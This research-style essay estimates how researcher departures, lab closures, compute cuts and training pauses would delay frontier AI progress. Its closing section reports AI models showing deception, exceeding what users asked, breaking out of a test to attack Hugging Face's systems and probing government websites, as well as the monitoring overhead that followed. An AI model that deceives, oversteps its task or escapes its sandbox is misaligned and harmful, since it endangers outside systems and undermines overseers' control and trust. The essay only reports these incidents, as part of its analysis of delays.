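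This prediction about a future lab depends on an assumption about how far progress relies on experiment compute. The modellers based that assumption on a poll of AI researchers. The predicted result is the opposite of Waldinger's finding that science departments suffered more from losing people than from losing buildings, but AI research needs far more equipment than those departments did.

### How much of the work AI already does

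A lab keeps its AI agents when researchers resign, so the share of its labour that it can lose to resignations shrinks as agents do more of the work.

The share of work done by AI has risen quickly. According to Google, AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving the code (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less time in total than humans.

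OpenAI's figure gives a rough range for how much labour would be lost if researchers left. Suppose half of them did, and that a day of an agent's work was worth as much as a day of a person's. If the agents could carry on without them, the organisation's total work would fall by 12%, from 4.1 units to 3.6. If each agent needed someone to direct it, and the remaining researchers couldn't direct more agents than they already do, the loss would be 50%.

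Agents can also supply some of the knowledge that people take with them when they leave. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting its internal research systems. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. If an engineer who knew why certain jobs kept crashing left, replacing that knowledge would once have taken months, but an agent that can read the code and logs may now find the answer in an afternoon.

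More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. In a survey by the independent evaluator METR (2026), participants typically said that AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, and METR gives reasons to doubt even those figures. METR also examined Anthropic from inside the company between August and October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI.

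People disagree about how much faster labour would have to be to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) guesses five times faster. It puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Model, a widely used forecasting model, at around eight. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the gain it had observed, or a speedup of roughly 40 times, which Redwood Research finds far too high. Converting these figures into elasticities makes them comparable with the earlier guesses.

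| Source | Change in labour | Change in pace | Implied elasticity | Pace after losing half the labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, low end | 900 times | 2 times | 0.10 | 93% |
| Anthropic | 40 times | 2 times | 0.19 | 88% |
| AI Futures Model | 8 times | 2 times | 0.33 | 79% |
| Greenblatt and Lifland, AutomatedCorp | 2,500 times | 20 times | 0.38 | 77% |
| Greenblatt and Lifland, SlowCorp | One 250th | One tenth | 0.42 | 75% |
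| Redwood Research | 5 times | 2 times | 0.43 | 74% |
| Forethought, high end | 900 times | 20 times | 0.44 | 74% |

The last column uses the same elasticity for gains and losses, which is only correct if σ = 1. If labour and compute are complements, the estimates based on large gains understate how much losing people slows progress. But several of these estimates are for people working faster, which should help more than hiring extra people, because large teams duplicate work and spend time coordinating. Losing half the headcount therefore removes less than half of the useful labour. The two errors are in opposite directions, so an elasticity of 0.2 to 0.5 seems reasonable for an ordinary mix of staff.

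### Whether AI can choose the experiments

The judgement of experienced researchers has been the hardest thing for labs to replace. If an AI system could choose experiments as well as a researcher who had left, the lab would avoid much of the extra testing that the departure would otherwise require.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability directly. Its eight new research problems cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. The AI system under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results. A separate coding agent, the same one in every trial, wrote the code and ran it with up to 40 hours of compute on a single H100. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

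Each system's multiplier measured how much less compute it needed than an expert to reach the same result. If the expert took 40 hours and the system took 20, the multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best systems' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results doubled every 14.6 months throughout, so recent systems' speed at reaching good results has improved faster than their ability to surpass those results.

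This is strong evidence that AI can replace some of the judgement that a lab loses, but the test leaves out the hardest part. Small experiments on one chip cannot show whether a system can predict which results will hold up in a model trained on a hundred thousand chips. Each problem also came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research usually lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. That drop could be due to chance, given only four problems, and the comparison put the model at a disadvantage because the human experts had been able to see their scores.

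A more specific weakness in the transcripts is that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The best human experts began by measuring how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. At a frontier lab, mistaking random variation for an improvement can waste weeks of computing.

Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the AI systems' final submissions and found no truly new component in them, or in about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. But the human experts didn't invent anything new in their final submissions either, so the test could not detect whether people are better at inventing, perhaps because 40 hours on one chip is too little for anyone to invent something new.

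### Work that still depends on a few people

Participants in the test were given problems to solve, but a research leader has to decide which problems are worth solving. That decision can commit thousands of chips for months, and AI still does little of this work. At OpenAI, high-level planning is a minimal share of what agents write, and people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention. According to Globaia, METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people.

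AI systems are also weaker at judging research proposals than at running experiments. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how often AI models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and about 77% for human researchers with one another. The test has only 92 pairs, and it measures agreement with experts rather than which proposal would have worked, but it covers the kind of open-ended choice that TasteVal leaves out.

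When part of a job is automated, the part people still do can become more important. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Programmers' productivity rose more than the firms' software output, because someone had to review the extra code. With AI agents, reviews took longer and more of the code needed changes. A firm like this could lose several programmers without much harm, but losing its best reviewers would delay everyone else's work.

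*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that complement one another, with a shrinking share that only people can do. A simple version of such a model divides research labour into directing the work and carrying it out, with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 between them. Without AI, losing half of either kind of labour reduces total effective research labour by 33%. If AI makes carrying out the work ten times as productive, losing half of the people who carry it out reduces the total by 8%, while losing half of those who direct it reduces the total by 48%.

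Even after losing half of its direction, the lab gets more done with AI than it would have without AI after the same loss. But an ordinary engineer's resignation now matters less than it did in 2024, while a research leader's may matter more, unless someone else at the lab can take over the decisions. The elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 are averages over a whole staff, so they apply better to a lab that loses a cross-section of its people than to one that loses the few who choose its direction.

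## Estimating the delay from five kinds of disruption

In 2026 Terence Coelho asked on LessWrong roughly how many technical AI researchers would have to quit to halve the pace of frontier progress over the next year. He later explained that he meant the most productive researchers, and that the labs could hire replacements immediately. One respondent guessed 25 to 1,000 people, with 75% confidence, but admitted to having no relevant knowledge and being poorly calibrated.

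The reply started from 25,000 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, about twice their current staff, to allow for hiring. The writer assumed that the top 1% to 10% contribute far more than everyone else. Since the top 1% is 250 people, losing the best 100 might halve the pace of progress. The range is wide mainly because the writer did not know how much more the best people contribute.

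### How unequal researchers are

Coelho suggested assuming that there are 10,000 researchers and that their contributions follow an 80/20 Pareto distribution. In this pattern, the top 20% of people produce 80% of the results, the top 4% produce 64%, and so on:

share of results from the top fraction p = p^0.139

The number of resignations needed to halve software progress depends on the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. If it is 1, the labs have to lose half their effective labour, which about 70 people supply. If it is 0.5, they have to lose three-quarters, because the square root of the remaining quarter is a half. That takes about 1,250 resignations. Both figures treat the labs as one pool and assume that nobody replaces the people who leave.

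| How unequal contributions are | Resignations that halve software progress, elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone contributes equally | 5,000 | 7,500 |
| The top 20% produce half | 2,000 | 5,100 |
| The top 20% produce 80% | 70 | 1,250 |

At an elasticity of 1, the answers in the last two rows differ about 30-fold, and few people could say with confidence which row is more accurate. A range of 25 to 1,000 is therefore too narrow, if anything. Coelho also asked about all frontier progress, not just software. If better software accounts for only 40% of that progress, no number of resignations could halve the total as long as the labs kept adding chips and had enough people left to use them.

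The 80/20 assumption seems to overstate how unequal researchers are. Taken literally, it means that the most productive 0.01% of researchers produce 28% of all output, while the median researcher produces a quarter of the average. If life scientists were that unequal, the death of a star scientist should have greatly reduced the field's output, but the total output of other scientists in the star's subfield did not measurably fall.

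The patent data also suggest that output is less concentrated than under an 80/20 distribution, where the top quarter of people produce 21 times as much as the bottom quarter. Among low-paid inventors, losing a partner from the top quarter of earners cost only about 2.4 times as much income as losing one from the bottom quarter. This evidence is indirect, because a survivor's lost income is a poor measure of what the dead partner contributed. Co-inventors of very highly cited inventors also lost much more. A distribution between the last two rows of the table seems most likely.

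Luck also explains some of the inequality in results. If ten people each pursue a reasonable idea and one of the ideas transforms the field, that person will look far more productive than the other nine, but losing them beforehand would not have set the lab back ten times as much as losing one of the others. This matters for Coelho's question because nobody can pick out next year's most productive researchers from last year's results.

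The scarcity of talent that the Brookings essay describes lengthens the time a lab needs to find replacements, a delay that Coelho's resignation count leaves out. Scarcity does not by itself make contributions unequal, since a hundred equally good people can be just as hard to replace as one genius and 99 assistants.

### A formula for lab delay

A simple formula combines the size of a loss with how long it lasts:

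D = T × w × [1 − (1 − f)^a]

D is the lab delay in months, f is the share of effective labour that the lab loses, T is the number of months until it has replaced that labour, a is the elasticity of software progress with respect to labour, and w is the share of the lab's progress that comes from software.

For example, if a lab loses a fifth of its effective labour (f = 0.2) and a = 0.5, its software progress slows to 0.8^0.5, or 89%, of its usual pace. If replacing the labour takes a year, the lab loses 11% of twelve months, or about 1.3 months, of software progress. With w = 0.4, this delays its models by about half a month.

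| Elasticity (a) | Delay if w = 0.4 | Delay if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 months | 0.8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months |
| 0.7 | 0.7 months | 1.7 months |

The value of w matters more here than the elasticity. By one rough split, two-fifths of past progress came from better algorithms, two-fifths from bigger training budgets and the rest from cheaper chips, which gives w = 0.4. Figures from Mertens and colleagues give only about 0.2, because techniques shared across the field added 0.7 to scores and extra compute added 2.9. But both estimates assume that extra chips produce progress whoever uses them. If a lab needs its best people to make a larger training run work, losing them also slows the progress attributed to compute, and w is closer to 1.

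An elasticity of 0.2 to 0.5 seemed reasonable for an ordinary mix of staff, so 0.7 is a pessimistic value that allows for the possibility that researchers and chips are poor substitutes for each other.

The share of effective labour is the hardest input to estimate, because it can differ greatly from the share of headcount. In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, one participant imagined a company with OpenAI's resources that employs only aliens. Their brains work ten times more slowly than ours, and the best of them is about as good a researcher as OpenAI's median technical employee. The participant guessed that this company would be perhaps ten times slower than OpenAI. If brains that are ten times slower provide a tenth of the labour, an elasticity of 0.5 accounts for a factor of about three. The lack of anybody above the median would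 have to account for the other factor of three, so on this guess the better half of OpenAI's staff provide most of its effective labour.

People who know the labs disagree about this. Some think that most of the labour is engineering, that plenty of researchers have good enough taste, and that fast execution matters at least as much as taste. If so, f would be close to the share of headcount lost. Others think that everything else depends on a few senior people's decisions about which approaches to pursue. In that case, losing 1% of its staff could reduce a lab's effective labour by a tenth.

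The formula also assumes that the lab's shortfall stays constant until month T and then disappears all at once. If new people arrive steadily through the year instead, the delay in the example falls from 1.3 months to 0.6 (with w = 1).

The delay may shrink further after that. In *Estimating the Substitutability between Compute and Cognitive Labor in AI Research*, software improves with a lab's effective research effort. In a model of this kind, a departure leaves the lab a fixed amount of research behind. If the lab's effort doubles in two years, it can then do that research in half the time, so a lab that is one month behind in 2026 can be only two weeks behind in 2028.

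### Broken teams and failed training runs

The formula treats a lab's staff as interchangeable, so it leaves out some effects of losing particular people, such as the damage to their teams. Inventors who lost their teams in bankruptcies filed about 6% fewer patents than colleagues who had worked alone, and co-inventors of someone who had died saw a larger decline. If losing collaborators makes everyone who stays at the lab 5–10% less productive for a year, the delay in the example grows by about 0.3 to 0.6 months, with w = 1. This assumption is on the high side because it applies the drop to everyone, while inventors who had never patented with the person who died saw no decline.

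Losing staff can also make a large training run more likely to fail. Someone who would have noticed a fault in the data may be gone, and the lab may have to start the run again. A run takes about three months in Epoch AI's illustration. If losing a fifth of the staff raises the chance of a failed run by 10–30 percentage points, the expected delay is another 0.3 to 0.9 months. Nobody outside the labs knows the true probability, and the expected delay is an average over cases where the lab loses no time and cases where it loses up to three months.

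Adding these together gives an allowance of half a month to a month and a half for a lab that loses a fifth of its effective labour. The allowance should be about twice as large, one to three months, when a core team leaves together, because fewer people remain who understand its unfinished work. For the loss of one senior person, it should probably be half a month at most.

These totals agree fairly well with the estimate that a lab would have to relearn 10–30% of what a core team knew. xAI needed 24 months to build a competitive lab, and 10–30% of that is about two to seven months.

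### Why the lead limits the frontier delay

If a disruption doesn't affect rivals, it delays the frontier by the lab's own delay or its lead over them, whichever is smaller. If a lab is three months ahead, a six-month setback delays the frontier by three months, and a one-month setback delays it by one.

The current lead appears to be between zero and three months. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released a little over two months earlier. At that rate of improvement, 5.5 points equals about two and a half months of progress.

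That is one benchmark among several, and OpenAI chose to publish it. On the broader Intelligence Index, only two points separated the top three labs in late October, and Google had been improving by that much in less than a month. The order also varies by task, so each lab may be ahead on something. If the three are equally likely to reach a given capability first, a disruption at one of them delays the frontier only a third of the time.

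OpenAI's *Cybersecurity action plan* argues that advanced capabilities spread quickly as competitors adapt and research gaps narrow, and that a few American labs are unlikely to keep frontier cyber capability to themselves for long. However, labs keep their strongest models private for a while, so their lead can be longer than public scores suggest.

### What rivals gain and lose

Departures usually affect rivals as well, since many of the people who leave join one. Axios describes frontier AI as a single, tightly connected ecosystem rather than a set of isolated competitors. With this in mind, the limit becomes:

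frontier delay = the smaller of D and (L − g + s)

L is the lead, g is the number of months that new recruits save the rival, and s is the number of months the rival loses because it learns less from the disrupted lab.

To see how large g might be, suppose two labs have 1,000 equally good researchers each and 100 move from the leader to the rival. The rival's labour grows by 10%, and at an elasticity of 0.5 its pace rises by about 5%. If the recruits need six months to settle in, the rival gains about 0.3 months in the first year. With a lead of three months, the limit on the frontier delay falls to 2.7 months. With no lead, the capability arrives about a week earlier, because the recruits speed up a lab that would have arrived at the same time as the leader.

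The rival gains more from the newcomers if it has spare chips than if they have to share a crowded cluster. Its progress can also slow at first, while its best people are busy explaining its code to them.

Lost spillovers have the opposite effect, since a rival may slow down a little when it has less to learn from the leader. Suppose a tenth of the rival's progress comes from the leader's ideas. If the leader slows by 10% for a year, the rival loses 1% of a year's progress, or about four days. If the leader closes, the rival loses the whole tenth, or more than a month per year, until it finds those ideas elsewhere. Rivals lose more if much of their progress comes from imitation, as it may for labs that train on a leader's outputs.

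### When every leading lab loses people

If a disruption hits all the leading labs at once, the lead no longer limits the delay. Suppose three labs would have reached a capability in January, March and April, and each loses six months. They now reach it in July, September and October, so the frontier delay is the full six months, however short the lead was. If the losses are unequal, the delay depends on when the first lab now reaches the capability. If the March lab loses only two months while the other two lose six, it gets there first, in May, and the frontier delay is four months.

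Researchers themselves could start such an event. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge. Its premise is that many researchers who worry about the race keep working because they feel powerless to change its direction alone. The pledge would address this by requiring them to give up their work only if others did too. No such collective exit has taken place, and researchers might come back quickly if the pledge were temporary.

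Labs would take longer than usual to replace the people they lost, because they normally recruit experienced people from their rivals, and the rivals would be trying to fill the same kinds of roles. They would have to train newcomers or rely more on AI agents.

If some developers were unaffected, there would still be a looser limit on the delay. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the leaders by about 3 to 10 months, depending on the test. If their developers kept up the same pace, they would reach the capability that much later than the leaders would have, whatever happened in America. But followers learn a great deal from the leaders, so they would probably slow down with nobody ahead to copy.

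### Estimates for the five kinds

The estimates below assume that the disruption hits the leading lab and that this lab is zero to three months ahead. Disrupting a lab that is some way behind would delay the frontier by close to zero, and could speed it up if the staff join the leader. The lab delays come from the formula, with *a* between 0.3 and 0.7 and *w* between 0.4 and 1, plus the allowance for broken teams and failed runs. The frontier delays are judgements that exclude cases where several extreme assumptions hold at once.

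| Disruption | Assumed loss of effective labour | Lab delay | Frontier delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One senior person joins a rival | 1–5% for up to a year | 0–1 month | 0–2 weeks | Moderate |
| Many people join rivals, one by one | 20% for a year | 1–3 months | From 2 weeks early to 2 months late | Moderate |
| A core team moves to a rival together | 50% for a year | 2–8 months | From 1 month early to 2 months late | Low |
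| The lab closes | All of it, permanently | The lab never gets there | 0–4 months | Low |
| People leave all the leading labs and quit the field | 20% at each lab for two years | 1–5 months | 1–5 months | Very low |

The upper estimate for one senior person assumes that they supplied 5% of the lab's effective labour, which is 50 times an equal share in a lab of 1,000 researchers. Only someone who sets the whole lab's direction could plausibly contribute that much, and most such labs have other people who could take over within a few months.

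A core team that moves to a rival together hurts its old lab more than the same number of people leaving separately, but it doesn't necessarily slow the frontier more. The team keeps its working relationships, and a rival with plenty of chips can benefit from them. The estimated delay ranges up to two months because the rival may have no spare chips, and the team has to learn new code before it can contribute.

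Of the four disruptions that affect one lab, a closure could cause the longest delay. However long the lab's own delay would have been, the frontier loses the lab's entire lead over its rivals, plus whatever they would have learned from it. The lab's staff can shorten this delay only after they find new jobs. A buyer that took over the lab's chips, code and people in one transaction could cut the delay to a few weeks. Buyers of bankrupt companies have similarly reduced delays for inventors who relied on their teams.

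The last row depends heavily on the assumed 20%. If every leading lab lost half of its effective labour for two years, the formula alone would give a delay of about 2 to 9 months, and the allowance would add more. Confidence in this row is very low because it extrapolates from evidence on small losses to an event with no precedent in AI.

These estimates also assume that the world's need for leading researchers stays the same during the disruption. If AI agents choose more of the experiments, both the share of labour lost and the time to replace it will fall, so estimates for 2026 will be too high for 2028.

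### Compute cuts and binding pauses

Losing a large share of its compute would slow a lab more than most losses of people would. If a 90% cut in research compute makes a lab progress at one-sixth of its usual speed, the lab does two months' worth of work in a year and falls ten months further behind for each year the cut lasts. At an elasticity of 0.5, a lab would have to lose 97% of its effective labour to slow down as much, even with w = 1. A compute cut at only one lab would still delay the frontier by no more than the leading lab's lead, while cuts at every lab would delay it by ten months a year.

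Slower growth in compute would have a milder effect but could last longer. In a conference talk summarised by AI Engineer, Becker compared forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete, with and without compute growth halving in 2028. He thinks it is reasonable to assume that progress is proportional to compute growth, unless AI starts to improve itself through software alone. On that assumption, halving the growth for two years would delay the frontier by a year. Any plausible wave of resignations at a single lab would cause a much shorter delay.

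A binding pause on large training runs would slow all the frontier labs at once, so their leads over each other would not limit the delay. But a six-month pause would probably delay progress by less than six months, since labs could keep improving their software through small experiments. If software improved at half its usual pace and accounts for 40% of progress, the labs would still make 1.2 months' worth of progress during the pause, for a frontier delay of 4.8 months. They would also have more chips by the end, and could make up some of that delay by starting with a bigger run.

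Staff who hadn't left out of boredom or disagreement could resume work the day the pause ended. If the pause bound only American companies, developers elsewhere would limit how long it delayed the frontier, as they would after a mass resignation.

### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a real example of a delay without departures. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but announced on 28 September that it would not. People had expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, above all in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed too much deception and went beyond what people had asked of it (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

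OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. Customers were delayed by that long if the two models are about equally capable, and by less if GPT-6.2 Astra is better. The gap is similar to the estimated delay to a lab that loses a fifth of its effective labour.

OpenAI's decision to shelve the model did not itself delay the frontier, because the company still had the model and could learn from it. The public frontier also kept moving during the gap, because rivals kept releasing models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, took first place on the Intelligence Index on 28 October.

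The pauses in training are more likely to have delayed the frontier. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning (training with rewards) for two weeks in the summer, after its models broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in August, while smaller training runs and tests continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its latest models on 25 September, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on government websites. The company expects to have to pause again, Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). It had resumed training by 23 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

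Except for the largest runs, the two pauses together lasted at most about six weeks, and research that didn't depend on the paused training could continue, so the lab delay was probably less than six weeks. Any frontier delay was even shorter if Google or Anthropic was less than six weeks behind. The effect may also take time to appear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the summer pause would affect later releases rather than the next ones (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

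The new safeguards could slow OpenAI more than the pauses did, because they stay in place. The company estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used to run the monitored models. If that applied to all of its research compute, OpenAI would have a sixth less for everything else. At an elasticity of one half, its progress would slow by about 9%, or roughly a month for every year. The actual slowdown should be smaller, since much of a lab's compute goes to work that doesn't need this monitoring.

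刘 reports that some readers doubted OpenAI's explanation. They connected the summer pause with recent departures of managers, and wondered whether labs would start citing safety to excuse training runs that had gone badly. They offered no evidence, and OpenAI had disclosed serious incidents that would justify a pause. But outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab paused for safety or because of departures or failed training runs, so it is hard to use release dates to measure how much delay a departure caused.
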